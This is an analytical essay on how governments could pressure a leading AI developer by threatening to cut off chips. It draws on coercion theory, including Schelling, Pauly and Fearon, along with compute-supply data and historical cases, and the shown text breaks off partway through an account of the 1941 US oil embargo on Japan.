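# Pairing threats to cut off chips with credible assurances to a leading AI project

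## How chip supply can be used to put pressure on a leading AI project

Building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and a handful of companies in a few countries make nearly all of them. A government that can stop those chips from reaching a developer can influence what the developer does, either by withholding them or by threatening to do so unless the developer accepts some limit on its work. Withholding chips requires only control of the supply, but a threat must also change the developer's decision. The decisions that matter most are those of the leading AI project, meaning the company, state programme or partnership that is ahead in building the most capable systems.

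Suppose Taiwan, home of the company that makes most of the world's AI chips, tells the leading American developer that deliveries will stop in sixty days unless it agrees to train no model above a stated size and lets inspectors check. The developer will ask whether Taiwan would really carry out a cutoff that would cost its own industry a fortune, and whether it could get chips elsewhere. But even if the developer believes the threat, it has little reason to agree unless it also believes that deliveries will then continue, that Taiwan won't make a harsher demand a month later, and that competitors won't overtake it while it complies. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that threats of every kind work only if the target believes that complying will spare it.

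The nearest precedent is a small one. In September 2025 Taiwan began to require pre-approval for most chips sold to South Africa, which had tried to downgrade Taiwan's representative office and move it out of the capital. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) described this as the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country closely allied with China. Taiwan suspended the measure two days later. BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025) took the suspension as a sign of discomfort with using chips this way, while Taiwan's Foreign Ministry linked it to a South African request for negotiations, and both explanations may be true. In November the foreign minister said chip export curbs were still among the options being assessed, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future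 Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

### Threats, promises and plain refusals

Coercion means changing what a target chooses to do by threatening harm that it can avoid. If a landlord threatens to end a tenant's lease unless the tenant stops subletting the spare room, the landlord is the coercer and the tenant is the target.

Deterrence is coercion meant to keep the target from starting something, as when a shop posts a sign saying it will prosecute shoplifters. Compellence is coercion meant to make the target stop something or do something, as when a driver is told to move a car by noon or have it towed. The imagined Taiwanese demand would deter a developer that has not yet begun a training run above the limit, but it would compel a developer halfway through such a run to abandon work it has already paid for.

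Denial is withholding something to keep the target weak, whatever the target does. For example, a baker might refuse to sell sourdough starter to a rival at any price because he wants a weaker competitor. Assurance is a stated or implied promise not to punish a target that complies. A library gives this assurance when it waives the fine on any overdue book returned by Friday. Without the waiver, a borrower who owes a lot may as well keep the book. A coercer has to provide both a threat and an assurance, but what makes the threat more believable often makes the assurance less believable. Researchers call this problem the assurance dilemma.

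### What a project needs from outside

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Four American companies design most of them, and Huawei designs its own in China. The American companies send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the logic dies (the processors themselves) and packages them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component. Only one company builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. The market shares below come from two publications by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. One is an overview, *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the other is a study of supply bottlenecks, in which Epoch AI also estimated how long before shipment each part enters production.

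| What the project needs | Who supplies it | Governments with a hold on it | When a cutoff would reach the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators | Nvidia (over 66% of AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025), Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | With the next delivery |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | After 8 weeks or more |
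| Chip fabrication and packaging | TSMC (about 90% of advanced fabrication) | Taiwan, and the United States through its export rules | After about 16 weeks for fabrication, 8 for packaging |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (all of them) | Netherlands, United States | Slowly, since installed machines go on printing |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators near the data centre | The host country | At once, including for chips already installed |

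Inventories would lengthen those delays. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory are also scarcer than advanced logic dies. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four American designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A project short of dies could in principle outbid phone makers for factory time, but one short of memory or packaging would have few other buyers to outbid. The shortage of memory gives South Korea, home to two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, more influence than the usual accounts, which focus on Nvidia and TSMC, suggest.

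Electricity differs from the rest because no foreign supplier controls it, and only the country where a data centre stands can readily turn it off. An accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state.

### Why chips are easier to control than the rest of AI

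*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for governing AI through compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. The case rests on four properties. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings the size of football fields, with correspondingly large power lines. It is excludable, because anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent it from someone who does, whereas data and algorithms can be copied across borders at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, for example. Compute is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in a few firms that newcomers cannot quickly replace. The UN Scientific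 Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the same four properties after a fifth, that compute is necessary, and notes that the amount used to train frontier models had doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

The four properties in that 2024 paper have not held up equally well. The largest sites have, if anything, become easier to detect. The paper's example of a big cluster had 20,000 chips and drew about 25 megawatts, while OpenAI alone reported 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group without an intelligence agency's resources, covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites in its *AI data centers*. The remaining 56% is roughly what outsiders still miss.

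Smugglers have partly evaded efforts to cut off China's chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that they brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

Inspectors can count chips as easily as before, but they can infer less about a developer's AI capabilities from the count. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, a range too wide to justify planning around its midpoint. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that limits on training compute do not cover this. This matters for the Taiwanese demand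 because a developer could honour a cap on training and still keep improving its systems, so the coercer might get less than it expected.

The concentration of chip supply has held up best. Barnett works at an institute that favours an international halt to frontier AI and has reason to worry about leaks, but still judges that tracking new chip production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold. A threat to stop deliveries relies on tracking new production.

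### What a cutoff leaves running

A cutoff stops a project's chip flow, the new chips it receives each month, but doesn't affect its chip stock, the chips it already has. Analysts measure both in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock at about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, an average flow of about 113,000 a month. If deliveries had stopped on the last day of 2024, OpenAI would have kept all the compute it was using, but it would have finished 2025 with less than a quarter of the compute it actually had.

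A project whose chip stock is frozen can still do a lot with the chips it has. With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. Its algorithms also keep improving if it can spare enough chips for experiments. At the low end of Barnett's range, a frozen stock can do after one year what would previously have taken three times as many chips. But a rival that can still get new chips has the same algorithmic gains plus more hardware, so the frozen project falls behind. OpenAI's hardware, for example, grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025.

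The target's chips also become outdated. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. That is a long time for a coercer to wait, but each month of a cutoff now deprives the target of more new computing power than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's total stock at the end of 2025.

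A developer that can no longer get new chips may still rent old ones, unless the coercer can also stop the owners from renting them out. The five developers in Epoch AI's user data (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) had about 6 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at 5 million, a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million.

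OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and lease the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The US government has authority over those companies, so it could cut off access to chips already in use as well as new ones. Taiwan and the Netherlands have no comparable power over chips already in use, and they will not get it unless chips come to carry licences that expire without renewal from abroad.

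### Who could threaten whom

A government is in the strongest position when the leading AI company is in its own country. It has legal authority over the power supply, the cloud companies and the developer itself, and it needs no foreign consent. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users from its strongest models, then lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later after negotiations. The order concerned customers rather than chip deliveries, but it gives some idea of how fast a home government can act. Such a government holds back mostly out of self-interest, because the company's lead over foreign rivals is also the country's.

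The Netherlands is the clearest case of an allied supplier state that holds a chokepoint over a foreign project but has limited freedom to use it. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, but Casteels points out that an American division of the company builds the light source in San Diego, that less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe, and that US law lets Washington control foreign products that depend on American technology. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match US export controls or see that power extended to any machine with a single American component. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argue that the dependence is mutual because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep the machines from China. It is mutual, but the Netherlands would find it much harder to replace American markets and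 parts than Washington would to do without Dutch consent.

The European Union could strengthen the Dutch position. The law firm Steptoe has raised the possibility that the EU would use its untested Anti-Coercion Instrument to stop the flow of ASML's products. By contrast, Europe 2031, a scenario by AI researchers, describes a 2028 in which Washington presses the Dutch to cut exports to China, other member states offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return. Even if the EU did stop the flow of ASML's products, the effect would be slow, since TSMC's installed machines would keep working for whoever TSMC chose to supply.

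A coalition of states might do better, and several proposals rely on one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its members buy AI chips and chipmaking equipment and forbid sales of either to non-members. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, but equipment sales would not, because chips fall out of use within a few years while equipment lets a state make its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chip-producing states withhold the best chips from unregulated "compute havens". Both schemes work most easily against a small outsider. The harder target is what Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call a US National Project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development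 worldwide. A coalition against that project would have to hold together Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and probably Japan, all under American pressure. The United States also has its own chip designers and power stations, and most of the world's chip stock.

The leading AI projects are now American. All five developers in Epoch AI's user data belong to US companies, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, against about 10% in China. Yet most of the practical experience of withholding chips comes from US controls on China, which is behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A developer that far behind in hardware can respond to a cutoff by smuggling chips, renting compute abroad or building a domestic industry, and Chinese companies have tried all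 three. But it has little prospect of reaching the most advanced systems before the shortage holds it back. A leading project with a million H100-equivalents already running might have that prospect, so it could respond quite differently to the same threat.

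## Why a threat fails unless the target believes that compliance will spare it

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that the warning "One more step and I shoot" contains a promise as well as a threat. It stops an intruder only if he also believes that he won't be shot once he stops. An intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop, and may draw a gun of his own. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, Schelling added that complying must hurt the target less than the harm the coercer can do, just as a person won't pay a thousand dollars to avoid a hundred-dollar fine, even if the fine is certain.

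A promise to spare a target that complies is easier to believe in deterrence than in compellence. If a guard has let an intruder stand still unharmed for an hour, the intruder has evidence that standing still is safe. A general who orders an enemy to move back a mile has given no such evidence that he won't then demand a second mile, and Schelling thought that little except a long record of keeping one's word could supply it. Similarly, if a developer hasn't yet started the training run that Taiwan wants to prevent, each on-time shipment is some evidence that chips will keep arriving while it holds back. A developer halfway through the run has to abandon it before finding out whether the shipments will continue.

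One of Schelling's examples is a supply cutoff. In June 1945 French forces under Charles de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France meant to annex, and they said they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army depended completely on those supplies, and it withdrew. Schelling admired the method because it avoided a fight and left the next decision to the French. But the assurance that supplies would resume was easy to make credible in this case, because the French could meet Truman's demand with one visible act, leaving the valley, and the United States had its own reasons to keep supplying an ally.

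A cap on AI training has no such end point, because the developer must comply indefinitely. Schelling noted that when compliance takes time, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can repeat. Chip deliveries suit a repeatable threat well, since a supplier can stop them again in any month. But that also gives the developer reason to worry, because the supplier can attach a larger demand to the threat next time.

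### The arithmetic of a threat

Four quantities turn the argument into a formula. Let p be the chance that the coercer punishes a target that defies it, and q the chance that it punishes a target that complies. Let C be what the punishment would cost the target, and D what the demand would cost it. A target that defies expects to lose pC. A target that complies pays D for certain and still expects to lose qC. Complying is the better choice when D + qC is less than pC, or

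(p − q)C > D

Suppose the punishment would do the target 100 units of harm and meeting the demand would do it 40. If the target puts the chance of punishment at 0.9 after defiance and 0.1 after compliance, complying reduces the expected harm from punishment by 80. This is more than the 40 from meeting the demand, so the target complies. If the coercer then makes its threat more certain but its promise much less so, and the chances become 0.95 and 0.6, complying reduces the expected harm by only 35. The target now defies the coercer, even though it finds the threat more believable than before.

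| Threat and promise | p | q | C | (p − q)C | Response when D = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely punishment, firm promise | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 80 | Complies |
| Near-certain punishment, doubtful promise | 0.95 | 0.6 | 100 | 35 | Defies |
| Even odds of punishment, very firm promise | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 45 | Complies |
| Near-certain punishment, doubtful promise, twice the harm | 0.95 | 0.6 | 200 | 70 | Complies |
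| Certain punishment either way | 1 | 1 | Any | 0 | Defies |

The numbers are invented, and no developer could estimate its own precisely, but they illustrate how a threat with even odds can succeed where a near-certain one fails. With these costs, even a threat that the target regards as certain stops working once q reaches 0.6. Greater harm can make up for a weak promise, as in the fourth row, but no amount of harm is enough when there is no gap between p and q.

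If a step that a coercer takes to look more serious leaves C unchanged, it therefore helps only when it raises p by more than it raises q. When p is already 0.9, the step can add at most 0.1 to it, and it can easily raise q by more than that.

### Why coercers punish targets that have complied

Much of the theory of coercion treats q as close to zero. Carrying out a punishment also hurts the coercer, so a coercer that has got what it wanted should have no reason to punish. The political scientist Reid Pauly disputes this in a 2024 article and a later book. His *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* builds a theory of coercion around the assurance dilemma. In the formula, this dilemma means that p and q tend to rise together.

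In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) gives several reasons why a coercer might punish a target that has complied. Some coercers are insincere, as Japan was in 1941 when it kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States after it had decided on war. Others want to make an example of the target. In 1975 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, pressed for air strikes on Cambodia even after it had released the forty crew members of a captured American ship, the *Mayaguez*, because he wanted to deter other would-be hostage-takers.

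A coercer that sincerely means to keep its promise may still punish a compliant target over a different dispute. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for five American detainees. Iran released them in September, and the money moved to Qatar. Before Iran had drawn on any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. A developer that accepts a cap on training could likewise lose its chips in a later dispute about foreign customers.

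Coercers can also lose control of their own side. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed terms for the surrender of a British garrison of 2,300 at Fort William Henry. His Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder, which the terms denied them. They attacked the departing column and inflicted dozens of casualties. Legislatures can cause the same problem. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia, so a Russian concession to the White House would not necessarily have ended them.

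This complicates the chip coalitions that several proposals rely on. Together, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States could impose a cutoff that would be very hard for a developer to evade, which raises both p and C. But each government would have its own export rules and reasons for keeping them. A developer that satisfied two of the three might still get no chips, and it would have to include that possibility in q. A government that wrote its restriction into law to show it was serious would create a similar risk, because it could no longer lift the restriction quickly.

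Pauly's last reason is that the coercer can learn something new from a concession. A target that admits inspectors may reveal more than the coercer suspected, and the coercer may respond with anger or a bigger demand. This seems quite likely with an AI developer. Inspectors who came to check the size of a training run could find a system far more capable than anyone outside the company had assumed, and the government that sent them might decide its original cap was too high.

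The target usually can't tell which kind of coercer it faces. Troops on a border look much the same whether they are there to frighten or to invade, and governments mostly threaten rivals with whom they have many other disputes. Governments also put little effort into assuring targets that compliance will spare them. In the national security strategies that the United States has published since 1987, Pauly counted thirteen times as many threats as assurances, on average. On his account, an assurance doesn't have to be perfect, because every concession is a gamble and targets accept worse odds when the punishment is more severe. He also thinks that a deal is possible if the target believes the coercer will relent, even if it fears that the coercer will start again later. That may be less true of a project that needs new chips every month, because each month gives the supplier another chance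 to break its word.

### What power and past restraint do to each belief

Pauly's argument implies that a strong coercer has a particular handicap. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, develops and tests this point. They argue that a powerful state is more likely to carry out its threats because it expects to win, and more likely to come back with further demands for the same reason. Extra power therefore raises both p and q, and theory alone can't settle whether it helps. A reputation for restraint, by contrast, should lower q without changing p. A state earns this reputation by keeping its bargains and not pressing targets that have complied. The reputation suggests that the state's aims are limited, and gives it something to lose by breaking its word.

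The test was a survey experiment in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu or Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and threatens to harass US forces in the East China Sea if it refuses. The researchers randomly varied which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam about other islands or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to act if the United States refused, how likely it was to act even if the United States gave way, and how firmly the United States should resist.

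| What respondents read about China | Belief in its threat (5-point scale) | Belief in its promise (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It has military superiority | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| It kept its earlier agreement | No significant effect | +0.35 | −0.25 |

These estimates control for respondents' party, education and other characteristics. The results supported all four hypotheses. Power made the threat more believable and the promise less so, while a record of restraint made the promise more believable without detectably weakening the threat. In the researchers' simulations, that record made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

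More power also helped China get its way on balance, because it made the threat more credible by about twice as much as it made the promise less credible. Cebul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the United States struggles to coerce others because of its overwhelming strength, which goes beyond what their experiment showed. Their explanation for the gap is plausible. The median respondent thought China had only an even chance of carrying out its threat, so more power could raise that estimate a lot. If everyone already believed a coercer's threat, more power would add little to p and could still raise q, but the experiment didn't include a coercer of that kind.

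The study also measured ordinary Americans' opinions about an invented crisis rather than the choices of people with something at stake. Cebul and colleagues reply that officials think further ahead than the public does and should care more about what follows a concession. They got similar results from the respondents who most resembled policymakers. The effects are modest, at most about a third of a point on a five-point scale, but they came from only a sentence or so about one past agreement. A developer would have much more evidence about a government that had been keeping or breaking agreements for decades.

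### When a coercer needs to give an assurance

Schelling held that every threat needs an assurance, but Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus reached what looks like a narrower conclusion in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), using a mathematical model of how states bargain when war is possible. Threats are useful in most disputes, because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, and a state that makes threats can get a better settlement within that range. Assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them, which happens in the model if the parties place too little value on intermediate outcomes or if power is shifting between them.

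The two positions are compatible because they define assurance differently. Kydd and McManus study assurances that a state decides to give, while Schelling and Pauly include the unspoken promise in any conditional threat that compliance will spare the target. A driver told to move a car by noon doesn't need a pledge that the city won't tow it once it is gone, because q is already near zero. The model shows in which disputes the unspoken promise is too weak to rely on. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, adds two conditions from the same line of research: the target must be unsure how far the coercer's ambitions extend, and the coercer must prefer limiting its demands to fighting.

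Shifting power matters because a concession can leave the target less able to withstand later pressure. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications, and within six months Germany had occupied the rest of the Czech lands. To account for this, the formula needs a separate value for the loss from punishment after compliance. Suppose that p is 0.9 and q is 0.3 and that, as before, punishment means a loss of 100 and meeting the demand a loss of 40. The target's expected loss is 90 if it defies and 70 if it complies (30 from possible punishment plus 40 from the demand), so it complies. If complying would weaken the target so much that the same punishment would then mean a loss of 200, the expected loss from compliance rises to 100 (60 plus 40), and the target defies.

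Both of the situations Kydd and McManus describe could easily arise with a leading AI project. A developer that has stopped its largest training run for a year will have less to bargain with when the next demand comes, especially if its rivals have kept training. And if it believes that second place is worth little, any compromise the coercer offers will look much like defeat, so it may choose to race instead. A supplier that threatens such a project therefore probably needs to promise explicitly to spare it if it complies.

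Stating the promise won't be enough either. Yoder argues that it is generally harder for a state to show good intentions than to show determination. A determined state can often do things that would hurt only a bluffer. Friendly gestures tend to leave even a sincere state exposed, so sincere states hesitate to make them. For instance, a government that delivered a year's worth of chips in advance would show good faith but give up most of its hold on the developer. Yoder adds that restraint by a rising state proves little, since the state may be behaving well only until it no longer has to. The same doubt would apply to a supplier whose control of the chip market was growing.

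### Whether weak threats and large demands explain most failures

Coercion usually fails. Pauly collects estimates that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31% of the time, depending on how the researchers counted, and cites an average of 35% across the major studies of coercion. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, found a success rate of 36% for coercers that spend more on their armed forces than their targets do. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found a rate of 30% for nuclear compellence. Attempts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons did much better in Pauly's own count, succeeding in 15 of 21 cases (71%). But he counted any nuclear concession as a success, even a temporary one, and a stricter standard would lower the figure.

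These rates are hard to explain if strength is enough, but they don't show that poor assurances are to blame. Under the formula, a threat can also fail because the target doubts it (low p), finds the punishment bearable (low C) or finds the demand intolerable (high D). Cebul and colleagues attribute to Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain the argument that the United States can use force with so little sacrifice that its threats are no evidence of determination. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, emphasises the demand. Coercers want the largest concession they can get without a war, but a larger demand makes war more likely. The recorded cases may also be unusually hard, since a target that is inclined to give way may do so before anyone threatens it.

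The survey experiment is the best answer to this objection. Every respondent read the same demand and the same threatened punishment, but those who learned that China had kept its last bargain were less willing to resist. Weak threats and large demands can't explain that difference. In Pauly's four nuclear case studies, concessions followed more closely on improvements in the assurance than on improvements in the threat. That is suggestive, but he chose the cases and judged how believable each threat and promise was. The objection also gets some support from Iran, which scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the US invasion of Iraq, though nobody had tried to assure it. Pauly replies that Iran conceded only in part, moved some of the work out of sight and then sought assurances. His reply is fair, but a sufficiently frightening threat did achieve something by itself, which is consistent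 with the fourth row of the first table.

It is often hard to tell whether a demand was too large or an assurance too weak. In 2002 and 2003 the United States demanded that Saddam Hussein give up his forbidden weapons, but refused to promise that he could then stay in power. He could have survived the stated demand. If he expected Washington to remove him anyway, what he did could be explained equally well by a high q or by a second, much larger demand behind the first.

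The choice of description affects the remedy. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser argues that weak states resist strong ones partly to avoid a reputation for giving in, and that coercers can offset this with smaller demands or side payments. Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that the target expects more demands whatever it does. Pauly objects that a bribe does not reduce the target's suspicions. Sechser's side payments could still work, however. In the second row of the table, the target defies because 35 is less than 40, and a payment worth more than 5 would change its mind without making it more trusting. But it would have to receive the payment in advance, because it would not trust a promise to pay later.

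No study has established what share of failed threats would have succeeded with better assurances. For a chip cutoff, whether better assurances would help probably depends on who makes the threat. The leading American developer would have reason to doubt that Taiwan, which backed off so quickly over South Africa, would start a far costlier cutoff or keep it up, and better assurances would not remove that doubt. The developer would have less reason to doubt a threat from Washington, but making that threat harsher would gain little, because the developer would mainly worry about what Washington might ask for next.

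## When a threatened project would rather race than comply

The formula (p − q)C > D assumes that a target will either comply or carry on and risk the punishment. A leading AI project may have a third option, which is to race. A cutoff leaves its existing chips running, so the project can speed up its work and try to reach a position where the threat no longer matters before the shortage slows it down. It might only need to finish the system that the coercer wanted to prevent. In the extreme case, it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else and keep that position.

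### Adding racing to the model

Let s be the chance that racing succeeds before the cutoff takes effect, and L the loss if it fails. The project's expected loss is then (1 − s)L from racing and, as before, D + qC from complying and pC from plain defiance. It picks the option with the lowest expected loss. The table below assumes a loss of 40 from meeting the demand, a 30% chance that a race succeeds, and a loss of 200 if it fails.

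| Threat and promise | C | p | q | Comply | Defy | Race | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild threat, firm promise | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 90 | 140 | Complies |
| Mild threat, weak promise | 100 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100 | 90 | 140 | Defies |
| Threat to survival, firm promise | 200 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 60 | 190 | 140 | Complies |
| Threat to survival, weak promise | 200 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 160 | 190 | 140 | Races |

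These numbers are only illustrative, but the last two rows contain the same threat, and whether the project complies or races depends only on the promise. A coercer that responded to the race by making its threat more certain would achieve nothing, because p affects only how harmful plain defiance would be to the project, an option it has already rejected.

When the threat is this severe, q and s matter most because each multiplies a loss of 200. Lowering q from 0.6 to 0.5, or s from 0.3 to 0.2, would make complying and racing equally bad for the project. The coercer would have to halve its demand to get the same effect.

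L also matters, but the coercer has limited control over it. Under a mild threat, a project that races risks twice as much as one that only defies. When the threat is to the project's survival, C is as large as L, so racing adds no further risk. The coercer could announce a worse punishment for racing, but it can add little once it has threatened to destroy the project.

The model also sets the loss from a successful race at zero, though success might bring an enormous gain. If the project in the first row valued success at 350, its average loss from racing would fall from 140 to 35. That is less than the 40 it would lose by meeting the demand, so even a perfect promise would not stop it from racing. Assurances about chips can influence a project only if the threat is its main reason for wanting to race.

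### Why a closing window favours acting now

The table holds s fixed, but a project gradually loses its ability to race while it complies. If a year of compliance cut s from 0.3 to 0.1, the loss from racing would rise from 140 to 180. The coercer would know this and have less to fear from breaking its promise. The project therefore has to judge the promise by what the coercer will want to do in a year.

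This is a commitment problem: a party would gain by breaking its promise later, so nobody believes the promise now. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses the idea to explain why a state might start a war that both sides would rather avoid. In his model, one state is growing stronger and the other knows it. The rising state would like to keep the peace by promising to make only moderate demands in the future. But once it is stronger it could get more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The declining state may then prefer to fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account, it mainly fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, and it may not expect an attack at all.

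Neither state in the model is deceitful or mistaken about the other, so better communication can't easily solve the problem. Fearon's example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more concessions, and this led to a war both sides had wanted to avoid.

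How big must the shift in power be? Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a simple condition. Let d be the share of the disputed benefits that fighting would destroy, and Δ the amount by which the rising state's chance of winning will increase. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, an expected shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough, but if war would destroy half, no shift is large enough. Powell showed that the same mechanism can operate when a concession causes the shift, as it would have in Finland. In either case, the shift must be large and fast compared with how much fighting would destroy.

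A chip cutoff could easily produce a shift of that kind. The project is strongest relative to its supplier and its competitors on the day deliveries stop, or on the day it accepts a cap that others don't share, so if racing can work at all, that is the best time to start.

The coercer may also have limited time to act. Barnett and Scher note that threats to interfere with AI projects depend on the projects being visible and vulnerable. Projects are likely to be both while leading systems need many thousands of chips, but this could change. A supplier that expected to lose its leverage would have reason to use it soon, perhaps before the project had broken any rule. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on the race to build AI that matches people at most valuable tasks, Karl Mueller argues that beliefs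 matter more here than facts. Even if no AI system could disarm a rival, the fear that one was close could prompt a preventive attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence and concludes that pre-emptive war is a significant risk in that period.

Fearon was more cautious about pre-emption, in which each side attacks because striking first is such an advantage. He pointed out that even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, they did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought the fear of being attacked first mostly makes other disputes harder to settle. The same seems true of chips. A supplier and a project with no other dispute would be unlikely to come into conflict just because each could move first, but that possibility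 could make an unresolved dispute over a training cap much more dangerous.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees more danger in a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress, and suggests that a fast, open race might be more stable. But a project racing to escape a threat has a strong reason to hide its progress, so the race would probably be fast but secret. Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and a cutoff date would give a racing project another reason to shorten its safety tests.

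### How an adjustable measure became a total oil embargo

Japan faced a similar choice in 1941. It depended on the United States for oil, had a limited stockpile, and saw a way to end that dependence by force. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Jeffrey Record, 2009) describes how the choice arose.

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in September 1940 it allied with Germany and Italy. The United States restricted exports to Japan in stages: aviation fuel and some scrap metal in July 1940, all scrap iron in September, iron ore and steel in December, and copper and other metals in January 1941. Other oil shipments continued, even though they were the strongest source of American leverage. Japan imported 90% of its oil, and 75 to 80% of those imports came from the United States.

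In *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, Bacon, a State Department official, gave the reasons for not cutting off Japan's oil. The armed forces were not ready for war in two oceans, and an embargo might drive Japan to seize British or Dutch colonies. Writing after the United States had frozen Japan's assets, Bacon thought the danger of such a seizure had receded for the time being because Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had left Japan open to attack from all sides.

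In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, which brought its forces within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets. His *Statement on the Executive Order on Freezing Japanese and Chinese Assets* (1941) put all trade involving Japanese interests under government control. He did not intend to stop that trade at once, and told a member of his cabinet that the order was a noose around Japan's neck, which he would jerk now and then. He wanted some oil to keep flowing because he expected a complete embargo to provoke an attack on the Dutch East Indies.

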